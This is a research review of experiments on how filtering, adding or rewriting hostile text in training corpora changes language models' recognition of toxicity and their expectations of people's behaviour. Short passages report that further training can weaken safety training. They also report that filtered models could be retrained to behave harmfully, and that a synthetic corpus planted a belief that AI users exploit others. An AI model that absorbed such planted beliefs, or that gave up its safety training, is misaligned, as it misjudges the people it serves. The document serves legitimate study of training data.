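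The classifiers also often flagged different sentences, so two developers could both say they had removed toxic text after deleting largely different material. FastText, the classifier used for the *Dolma* corpus, flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Perspective flagged only 459, and profanity-check flagged 90% of those.

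All five filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, although the difference was tiny for Perspective. The C4 list removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. Much of the difference may come from sexual content, since the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor. The study covered only people with entries in Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, so it shows little about how filters treat private people's quarrels.

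Quality filters were even less effective against the sentences that the other filters had flagged. The filter modeled on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the flagged ones. The one modeled on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text, the second by about a quarter. Such filters are especially likely to keep hostile text that is well written.

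Word lists also miss hostility that contains none of the listed words. Dodge and colleagues give innuendo and microaggressions as examples, and polite manipulation can pass for the same reason. A filtered corpus may therefore still contain plenty of cruelty but overrepresent the polite kind. A model trained on it could learn that people undermine each other at work but underestimate how likely they are to shout.

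### Novels and other long accounts of conflict

Fiction often explains why someone was angry, what the other person thought and how the quarrel ended, which a forum thread leaves out. It also often includes swearing, threats and violence. Longpre and colleagues found books that were high in both toxicity and quality. These books were the longest and most toxic documents in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus drawn from 22 sources. Documents classified as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile.

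A filter that removes a document whenever any passage scores too high can delete a book just because it is long. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless passage in 1,000. For a novel with 1,000 harmless passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A filter that averages scores over the whole book would probably keep it, and one that deletes single passages might remove only a scene where characters argue.

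Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the Pile without its books, which made up about 7% of the data. The model generated less toxic text, but its average score on question-answering tests fell by 2.7%, and its score on commonsense questions fell by 6.5%. Removing legal text, a slightly larger share of the corpus, lowered the average by only 0.6%. The experiment shows that books are valuable training data, but it removed gentle novels along with violent ones. A toxicity filter would remove only some books, and it is unknown how that would affect what a model predicts people will do in a conflict.

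### Losses measured in trained models

Welbl and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what a model loses. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, each after deleting documents that scored above one of three Perspective toxicity thresholds. The figures below are the average loss per token on new documents, so lower is better.

| Model | Training documents kept | Penalty on documents scoring below 0.1 | Penalty on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
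|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no Perspective filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Same size, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Same size, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Same size, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, no Perspective filter | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The strictest filter raised the penalty on toxic documents by 0.90, so the model typically gave each actual token in them about 40% of the probability that the unfiltered model did. General weakness doesn't explain this, because the strictly filtered model predicted clean documents better than the smaller unfiltered model did, but toxic documents much worse. The loosest filter deleted only 15% of documents but caused 60% of that increase. Even that filter was strict by normal standards, since Welbl and colleagues consider thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderation. All five models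 were also trained on a version of C4 that had already been filtered with the word list.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting non-toxic text. Its predictions worsened more for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English, and more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text better than text about European Americans.

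A higher penalty shows that a model predicts a kind of text less well, but it doesn't reveal whether the model is wrong about how often people behave that way. A low penalty can hide a large error of that sort. Welbl and colleagues proved this for a filter applied to a model's output. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's probability for a document *x*, *c*(*x*) the chance that the filter accepts it, and *Z* the average chance of acceptance. The filtered model's probability is then

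*p*′(*x*) = *c*(*x*) *p*(*x*) / *Z*

If the filter accepts every document with probability at least ε, then *p*′(*x*) is at least ε*p*(*x*), because *Z* can't exceed 1. For a document of *n* tokens, the penalty per token rises by at most −(ln ε)/*n*. If a filter accepts only one in 1,000 quarrels and each is 100 tokens long, the increase is at most 0.07 per token. The filtered system could produce quarrels almost 1,000 times less often than it should while the average penalty barely changed. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to filtering training data.

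Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found even larger dialect effects, but they worked with GPT-2 after its pretraining. They tried further training on nontoxic comments, two ways of steering the model as it generated text, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. They mainly measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With the other, perplexity on African American English went from about three times that on white-aligned English before steering to almost 400 times at a very strong setting.

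Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' writing with the original GPT-2's. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English. The researchers blame the labeled comments used in all four methods, because annotators often misread the dialect and many toxic comments target minorities. Detoxifying a model after pretraining can therefore also make it worse at understanding how some people speak, so this weakness in an assistant doesn't prove that its corpus was filtered.

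Researchers have found in tests that models trained on filtered text are worse at predicting toxic text, African American English and text about some groups. The effects of removing reclaimed slurs, violent fiction and testimony about abuse are inferred from what filters delete. The idea that a filtered model will predict that cruel people speak politely is also an inference.

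## Experiments that remove hostile text before training

In a filtering ablation, researchers test a filter's effect directly by training otherwise matched models on filtered and unfiltered data, then giving them the same tests. Welbl and colleagues did this with C4 and measured how well each model predicted toxic text. Most other ablations measure how well models recognize hostile text and how likely they are to write it.

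### Recognition after filtering

Longpre and colleagues ran the best-known ablation in 2023, with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They started from two corpora, the Pile and a version of C4 made without its word blocklist. For each filtered version, they deleted every document that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They filtered one more version of each corpus with the word blocklist instead. For C4, they also tried an inverse filter that deleted only the least toxic documents, with scores below 0.06. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so filtering reduced the variety of their training text but not the length of their training.

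Before testing recognition, the team fine-tuned each model (trained it further on labeled examples of the task) separately on three collections of messages. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, including implied ones. ToxiGen contains subtle toxicity toward minority groups. DynaHate contains hateful messages that people wrote to fool classifiers, and the team used its third and fourth rounds.

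Each score below is the percent chance that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic message as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect model 100. The last column averages the relative changes on the four tests.

| Version of C4 | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
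| Least toxic text deleted | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
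| Word blocklist | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% |

Light filtering, at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.9, deleted at most about 5% of the data, roughly what *Apertus* removes, and lowered the average recognition score by less than 1%. The strictest filter deleted 39% of the data and lowered the average by 5.2%, mostly because scores fell on DynaHate. In DynaHate's fourth round, the chance that the model would rank a hateful message below a harmless one rose from about 16% to 24%. On the Pile, the strictest filter deleted 40% of the data but lowered the average by only 2.7%, and no test score fell by more than 3.4 points.

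Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the team generally trained only one model per version. They also report scores for unfiltered C4 in a separate comparison of quality filters, and those differ from the scores here by as much as 1.9 points, which is more than any single loss at thresholds of 0.95 or 0.9. But on both corpora, the average fell with each stricter threshold, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

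Deleting the least toxic 8% of C4 gave the highest score on all four tests in the table. On Social Bias Frames, the model beat one of the two unfiltered scores by 2.0 points and the other by only 0.1, so the gain there may not be real. On DynaHate, it beat both by at least a point. Longpre and colleagues recommend this kind of filter to developers who need a model to detect toxicity, and suggest reducing the model's own toxicity later by other means.

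Fine-tuning makes these results harder to interpret. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on labeled messages before the test, and some differences between the models remained afterward. The differences might have been larger without fine-tuning.

### Question answering and toxic output

Filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Across more than two dozen question-answering datasets, the strictest filter on C4 reduced the average score by 2.7%, while deleting the least toxic text raised it by 1.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss may come simply from having less data.

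One group of these datasets is more relevant to how people behave because it includes SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, along with two tests of general and physical common sense. The group's score fell by 1.3% at the strictest threshold but rose by 2.9% at a threshold of 0.9. These results are only weak evidence against a large loss of social knowledge, because the paper reports the three tests only as a group and few of the questions are likely to be about hostility.

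Filtering changed the models' own writing much more than their ability to recognize toxic text. Without any fine-tuning, each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt in a standard set, and the team counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. The model trained on unfiltered text produced at least one toxic continuation for 41.8% of the non-toxic prompts, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered text. For toxic prompts, the figure fell from 84.6% to 55.0%.

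The source of the text mattered too. In separate experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile. Removing the "social" category, 1.2% of the data, changed average recognition by only 0.1%. But that category consists of technical chat, Hacker News, emails from the energy company Enron, European Parliament speeches and subtitles, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would lose without angry forum threads.

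Removing books lowered recognition by 1.3%, removing pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered it by 1.5%, and removing Common Crawl lowered it by 1.9%. The toxicity filter set at 0.7 lowered it by 1.0%, slightly less than removing books did, even though the filter deleted more of the Pile (9%). Models may therefore learn a good deal about hostility from novels and other books, as well as from people insulting each other online.

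### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard added hostile text instead of removing it. They mixed text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board into C4 and trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures with 0% to 25% 4chan text, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained the model twice on each mixture, from different random starting points.

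To test recognition, Li and colleagues gave the model four solved examples in the prompt and asked it, yes or no, whether a passage from ToxiGen was toxic. Accuracy rose steadily as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding and shows that the effect does not depend on fine-tuning. General knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. All of these scores are low, since guessing would score 25%.

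The researchers then trained a linear probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each probe used its head's activity to classify ToxiGen passages as toxic or not. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none, a small but statistically clear difference (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually accurate probes.

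Li and colleagues also checked which words in each model's vocabulary lay closest to the direction its best probe found. Among the nearest 50, they counted about 6 toxic words for the model trained only on C4 and 11 for the one trained with 4chan text.

### Entangled features

Li and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. A model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. Many features of text, such as toxicity, seem to correspond to directions in that space. Because a model has more features to represent than dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap.

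They define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(*i*) = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each **v** is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The definition ignores the sign because opposite directions also interfere with each other.

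Entanglement matters when developers try to change one feature without affecting the rest. If they push the model's activity *a* units along **v**ᵢ, they also move it *a*(**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ) units along **v**ⱼ. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.5. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would also push it 5 units away from informal speech, compared with only 1 unit if the overlap were 0.1.

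To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, the researchers trained a toy model with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three rules, each of which stepped through the same four symbols in its own repeating order. This gave the model 12 sequences, or features, to represent. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

√[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)]

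or more, which is 0.43 for 12 features in four dimensions. The researchers made one rule rarer than the others, varied how rare it was, and trained ten models on each dataset. When the rule was very rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As it became more common, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other features, which was about 0.8.

By analogy, a model that has seen few insults might not easily separate its representation of hostility from that of, say, slang or sexual content. The analogy is plausible, but Li and colleagues inferred entanglement in Olmo-1B from the more accurate probes rather than measuring it.

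### Steering a model that has read 4chan

If hostility has a clearer direction inside the model, developers should find it easier to suppress. Li and colleagues tested this with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activity of the model's 30 most informative attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model writes. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the average penalty per token on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general predictions.

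| Training text | Steering | Toxicity after ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity after RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
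| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model on both sets of prompts without steering, but less toxic on both with weak steering. Weak steering worsened both models' general predictions by only 0.03.

Stronger steering gives the 4chan model a less clear advantage. With medium steering, its penalty on web text is 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen prompts but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's penalty by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the C4 model. If toxicity were less entangled with everything else in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage to it, so the geometric explanation does not fit all the results.

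Li and colleagues found a benefit with direct preference optimization as well as with steering. Direct preference optimization is a post-training method that teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. After this training, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.67 for the model without any. With supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the difference was only about two points. The best share of 4chan text was 10% or 15%, depending on the method and the test, and toxicity rose again beyond that.

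A developer could therefore leave hostile text in the corpus and get a ruder base model but a more polite assistant. That assistant would not necessarily have a more accurate picture of how people behave.

### Further training on abusive communities

Several research teams have further trained finished models on text from abusive communities. This takes less compute than repeating pretraining and shows what exposure to such text adds.

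In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) took BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on about 1.5 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. Only about 17% of the messages they collected contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms, so much of the material was ordinary talk among people in hostile communities.

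Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT on three sets of labeled tweets and compared their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed abuse and false alarms. HateBERT scored 0.006 higher than BERT on offensive language, which is within the variation between runs. It scored 0.038 higher on abuse aimed at someone and 0.036 higher on hate speech against women and migrants.

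HateBERT's advantage did not always carry over to other kinds of abuse. When the team fine-tuned both models on the hate speech set, HateBERT scored 0.029 lower than BERT on the offensive language set and 0.035 lower on the abuse set.

Gajo, Muti and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identification and Forecasting of Hate Speech in Inceldom*, further trained BERT on a million posts from a forum for incels, mostly men who define themselves by their failure to find a sexual partner. This raised its F1 score for detecting hate speech on the forum from 0.845 to 0.872. The extra training helped most with posts that didn't use the community's slang, which were harder to classify, raising the score from 0.671 to 0.727. For posts that did use the slang, both versions scored 0.934.

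Training on only 10,000 posts produced about three quarters of the full gain, raising the overall score to 0.865. If that result holds for larger models, a developer could use a small amount of hostile text to restore much of the recognition ability that a filtered model loses.

### Other explanations for the results

Filtering out hostile text also shrinks the corpus, and either change could make a model worse. Longpre and colleagues' strictest quality filter deleted 54% of C4, more than any of their toxicity filters, yet recognition improved by 1.8%. A smaller corpus alone therefore doesn't explain why the toxicity filters reduced recognition. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, but their models with more 4chan text also trained on up to 28% more text overall.

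In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small BERT-like models on a corpus of about 100 million words, mostly of the kind a child might hear or read. Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus. They trained one model without those sentences and, as a control, another without an equal number of harmless ones. Both did slightly worse on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge than models trained on the full corpus, so that loss came from having less text.

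Only removing toxic sentences substantially reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites. Trhlik and colleagues did not test how well the models recognize hostile text, but their control shows that hostile sentences can affect a model in ways that an equal amount of other text does not.

The small size of the models is a more serious limitation. Longpre and colleagues' models had 1.5 billion parameters and Li and colleagues' had about a billion, while Reflection's open model has 501 billion. A larger model might learn what insults look like from the few that a filter misses, and the losses from filtering would then shrink as models grow.

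The effects of filtering could grow with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in scale and found that filtering was more effective in larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

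Results from filtering medical knowledge may not apply to hostility, though, because *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering protects less durably against harmful behavior than against scientific knowledge. When its researchers retrained variants of Maini and colleagues' filtered model to behave harmfully, the variants were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered models.

A recent experiment suggests that post-training can hide the effects of a filter. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers removed discussion of AI from the corpus and tested whether the resulting models behaved badly. They also added text about well-behaved AI to the training data of both the filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering made a marginal difference to the base models, and most of that difference disappeared after post-training. The filter targeted text about AI, so it is unclear whether removing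 hostility between people would have a more lasting effect.

The forum Li and colleagues used also differs from C4 in more than its hostility. Its posts are anonymous and conversational, and much of their slang and political content is rare elsewhere. The researchers did not add an equal amount of text from a civil forum for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from informal conversation in general. The forum is also unrepresentative of the text that ordinary filters remove, which includes quarrels between relatives or neighbors and swearing between friends.

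The tests may also over-represent the kind of text that filters delete. Perspective and the recognition tests both rely on people's judgments of offensive messages, so a model trained without the text Perspective flags will do worse at identifying text that similar annotators find offensive. It may have lost much less of its ability to recognize polite cruelty, which Perspective often misses. At Longpre and colleagues' strictest threshold, the loss was smallest on ToxiGen, the test with the most subtle hostility, although other differences between the datasets could also explain that.

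Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the toxicity of what the models wrote. Some of the large drop in toxicity may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, such as harmless mentions of gay people, as well as less abuse.

### From recognizing hostility to expecting it

None of these experiments compared how often a filtered model expects people to be hostile in a given situation with how often people actually were. A recognition score can't replace that comparison. Longpre and colleagues' score depends only on the order in which a model ranks messages. If filtering halved the model's estimate of how likely every message was to be hostile, the order and the score would stay the same.

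The continuations that base models write come closer to measuring what they expect. If every harmless prompt were equally likely to lead to a toxic continuation, Longpre and colleagues' figures would mean that about 2.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations were toxic, compared with 0.9% of the most strictly filtered model's. That would support the premise that a model's expectations follow its corpus. It doesn't show which model was more accurate, because the team did not compare the continuations with what people had written after those prompts. The team also limited each model to its 40 most likely tokens at each step, which changes the rates.

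Training on hostile text can make a model's expectations less accurate, as well as more informed. Given the unfinished sentence "Women are", BERT's most likely next word was "excluded", with a probability of 7.5%. For HateBERT, which was trained on text from banned communities, the three most likely words were all insults to women's intelligence, the first with a probability of 18.8%. Those predictions may be accurate for the banned communities, but they are terrible for most other places.

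Gajo and colleagues came closest to measuring a conditional rate. They trained their adapted BERT to predict from the first post of an English-language thread what share of the thread would be hateful replies. Its predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for a method that always guessed the average share. But they did not run the same test with the original BERT, so the result doesn't show whether training on a million of the forum's posts helped. They also used their own classifier to identify hateful replies.

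A direct test would use real forum threads that none of the models had seen, each cut off just after an insult. Researchers would have a filtered and an unfiltered base model write the next message many times, then compare the share of hostile replies with the share in the original threads. People, or a classifier unrelated to the filter, would have to judge the replies. A third model, trained with an equal amount of harmless text removed instead, would show whether any difference came from having less data. If people retaliated in half of the threads and only the filtered model's rate was as low as 10%, that would be the first direct evidence that sanitizing distorts a model's predictions of how people behave. If all three models retaliated about half the time, removing hostile text would not have distorted the filtered model's predictions of how people respond to insults.

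## Experiments that rewrite text about people

Rewriting text could distort a model's expectations of how people behave more than removing it would, because rewriting adds false evidence instead of leaving a gap. Most researchers who rewrite text have tested other effects, such as whether a model becomes less toxic, retains facts or refuses dangerous requests. A 2026 experiment is more relevant because it changed the motives that training documents attribute to people.

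### How rewriting works

Developers need ever more training text, and much of the text that people write is too private or too toxic to use as it stands. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, propose having a language model rewrite it. The team, at Google DeepMind, defines the task as finding the smallest change that meets a requirement:

minimize Δ(*x*, *y*), subject to *h*(*y*) = 1

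Here *x* is the original passage and *y* is the new one. The test *h* gives 1 if the new passage meets the requirement, such as containing nothing toxic, and Δ measures how much the two passages differ. The choice of Δ determines what the rewrite preserves. If removing a fact increases Δ but removing anger does not, the best rewrite keeps the facts and may drop the anger.

Jiang and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite toxic text. The model first lists any true facts in a pair of messages, then turns each fact into a question and answer, and finally rewrites both messages in neutral language. It must keep as much of the original detail as possible, including its "colloquial flavor", and must not add opinions. The prompt contains no instruction to preserve how the two writers felt about each other.

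*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses more of the trade-off mathematically. Its pipeline, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), has four steps.

1. The researchers train a small model on hate speech, so that it readily predicts hateful words.
2. They give a larger model a toxic passage and ask it for an acceptable version.
3. As the larger model writes, software compares its probabilities for the next token with the small model's. The software then lowers the scores of the tokens that the small model favors most by comparison.
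4. The larger model writes 18 versions, three at each of six levels of randomness, and software keeps the best one.

The adjustment during writing grows with the disagreement between the two models. If δ measures that disagreement at one position, the strength of the adjustment is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

When the models agree, δ and α are both 0 and almost nothing changes. When δ is 1, α is about 0.41, and the software can lower the scores of up to 41% of the vocabulary.

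A scoring rule then picks the winner among the 18 versions:

Score(*a*, *y*) = λ(1 − *t*(*y*)) + (1 − λ)*s*(*a*, *y*)

In this rule, *a* is the original text and *y* a rewritten version. The toxicity score *t* comes from the Detoxify classifier. The similarity *s* comes from another model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and *s* is higher when the two lists point in similar directions. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and Shao and colleagues set it to 0.5, which gives politeness and meaning equal weight.

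Suppose, with invented figures, that the pipeline has two versions of the neighbor's remark that the shopkeeper could not sell water in a desert. "You're hopeless at running a shop" has a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90, so its score is 0.80. "I'm not sure the lane is to blame" has a toxicity of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.75, so the pipeline chooses it with a score of 0.87. It would choose the first version only if λ were below about 0.34. The same conflict arises under any such rule, because contempt is part of what the neighbor meant and a version that keeps it will usually look more toxic.

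HSPD made models less toxic. Shao and colleagues further trained GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 640 rewritten texts and had it continue each test prompt 25 times. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18%. On prompts about disability, a subject missing from the rewritten texts, it fell from 40% to 19%. Accuracy on the MMLU exam dropped by only one percentage point, to 30.8%. However, the researchers used Detoxify both to select the rewritten texts and to score the trained model, which may exaggerate the improvement.

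### The 4chan test

Jiang and colleagues tried their method on the same 4chan board that Li and colleagues had mixed into C4. They sampled 100,000 discussions, took one message and one reply from each, and had Gemini rewrite both. The average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.19 to 0.13. The average for 100,000 conversations that Gemini made up was 0.14.

The team then trained Gemini Flash 8B, a smaller model, on the rewritten messages and tested it with 5,000 questions about facts in the originals. It answered 92% correctly, more than before the training. However, the test was lenient because it covered only facts that Gemini had picked out while rewriting, under instructions to keep them. The paper also gives no score for a model trained on the original messages.

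Such a test covers little of a quarrel. For example, one quiz question asks which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu. It is based on an exchange in which a 4chan user called the novelist George R. R. Martin a hack and said his books had as much insight as the Grand Slam menu at Denny's. Another user was incredulous and called Martin's work one of the greatest cultural achievements in history.

A further test measured how human the replies sounded by having Gemini Pro 1.5 judge whether an AI had written the model's replies to messages. Before the training, 4.2% of them passed as human, and afterward 31% did. No people judged the replies, so the result shows only that they became harder for one model to identify as AI-written.

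Rewriting also preserved variety. On a measure of how many word pairs two random texts share, where lower means more varied, the original messages scored 0.0037, the rewritten ones 0.0038, and Gemini's made-up conversations 0.012. A rewritten corpus can therefore cover nearly as many subjects as the original but contain a much narrower range of reactions.

### What a rewritten exchange loses

Jiang and colleagues print a few exchanges before and after rewriting. In one of them, two users argue about immigration.

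| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| The first user's charge | The other user wants the country "swarmed by foreigners" | The other user is "concerned about immigration" |
| Remark about voters | An obscene insult to the supporters of two parties | The other user thinks both groups of supporters hold similar views |
| Start of the reply | A sarcastic "Oh yeah" | "I understand your concern" |
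| Refugees | "fake refugees" | "the current situation with refugees" |

The rewrite turns the first user's accusation into a sympathetic summary that attributes nearly the opposite opinion to the other user. The reply now begins with a concession, whereas the original reply escalated the quarrel. A model could learn from the original that people respond to accusations with sarcasm, but the rewritten version shows two strangers trying to understand each other.

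The facts mostly survive the rewrite. Both versions of the reply mention guns, welfare and that immigrants helped build the country. The rewrite would therefore score well on a fact quiz, and its toxicity score would be low. Neither test would detect that the rewrite removed the anger and contempt and added a concession that wasn't in the original.

An exchange about engines changed in a similar way. One user insulted two others and told them to study electric motors before spreading nonsense. In the rewrite, he disagrees with an "assessment" and suggests "further research".

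The examples from HSPD include some worse failures. The pipeline changed a crude complaint that foreigners infuriate the writer to "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses the attitude. In another example, it replaced an antisemitic slur but kept the conspiracy theory that "the Jews have taken control". It also turned a wish to stab the members of a Muslim family one by one into a wish to "intervene harshly". Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone, and that they did not have people systematically check the rewritten texts.

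Neither team counted how often its rewrites reversed an attitude or invented a concession, so a handful of examples can't show how badly a whole corpus would mislead a model. The loss is also avoidable in principle, because a rewriter could report, as a news story would, that the second user answered sarcastically and insulted the first, without repeating the words.

### Turning harmful pages into lessons

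Maini and colleagues came closer to that kind of reporting in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rephrase those with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The new text had to explain why the subject was sensitive, and each sentence had to be harmless on its own. A lesson that meets this second requirement can hardly quote what a mob shouted, though it can say that the mob was cruel.

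The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then turned those conversations into moral lessons.

To measure each ingredient's effect, the researchers trained models on different mixtures, gave them ordinary safety training, and then trained them further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Afterward, the model trained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. Adding the rephrased pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

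Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on safe pages did worse because it had not learned how to respond to unsafe material. If they are right, removing unsafe text can leave a model less prepared to handle it, and training on rewritten versions partly corrects this. But the test measures what a model will do for a user, and a model that refuses every request for help with fraud could still be unable to estimate how common fraud is.

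The refusals might even lead the trained model to overestimate how often people refuse politely, though nobody has tested this. For variety, the researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with people's names or with roles such as student and teacher. The corpus therefore contains many scenes in which one apparent human proposes something wrong and another calmly explains why it would be harmful. Real people also agree, change the subject or lose their temper.

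### Changing the motives a model reads about

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested directly whether descriptions of people change what a model expects of them. They drew 1,625 scenarios from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use AI assistants. Each scenario combines a field, a role and a task. Another language model then wrote documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, about these scenarios in four versions that differ in the main motive they attribute to users.

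| Corpus | What most AI users want | A researcher who uses AI to review a field |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | To benefit others | Makes findings accessible to the public |
| Self-advancing | To pursue their own legitimate goals | Builds expertise and a career |
| Task-focused | To get the task done | Identifies the main themes |
| Antisocial | To exploit others | Leaves out contrary evidence and misleads funders |

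Each corpus has 12,358 training documents and about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues further trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, a finished model with 32 billion parameters, on each corpus. The figures below are averages over each corpus's three copies.

The models' stated beliefs matched their training text. After antisocial training, their answers to 97.8% of the test questions endorsed the claim that most users exploit others, compared with 6.7% for the original Qwen. When asked to divide 100 points among the possible main motives, they gave exploitation 68, and the original gave it 5. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed after a message stating that their recent training had been false.

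Kumar and colleagues also looked for the beliefs in the models' internal activity. Using sentences about cities and Spanish translations, they found a direction in the original Qwen's activity that separates true statements from false ones. Along that direction, each trained model represented its own corpus's claims as truer than those of the other three corpora.

The distrust extended beyond AI users to people in general. On a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the original model scored 4.00 and the antisocial model 1.67. Antisocial training also lowered the model's ratings of how good and how safe the world is, and prosocial training raised them.

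### Expected returns and money sent

In a trust game, the model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player can return any part of it. If the model sends all $10 and predicts that it will get less than $10 back, it is predicting a loss.

The original Qwen predicted that a stranger would return $11.30 and a user of AI assistants $10.60. The antisocial model predicted $9.73 and $7.04. The difference for strangers is uncertain because the three antisocial copies differed from one another by about as much. The difference for AI users is clearer. The prosocial model predicted higher returns than the antisocial model from both groups.

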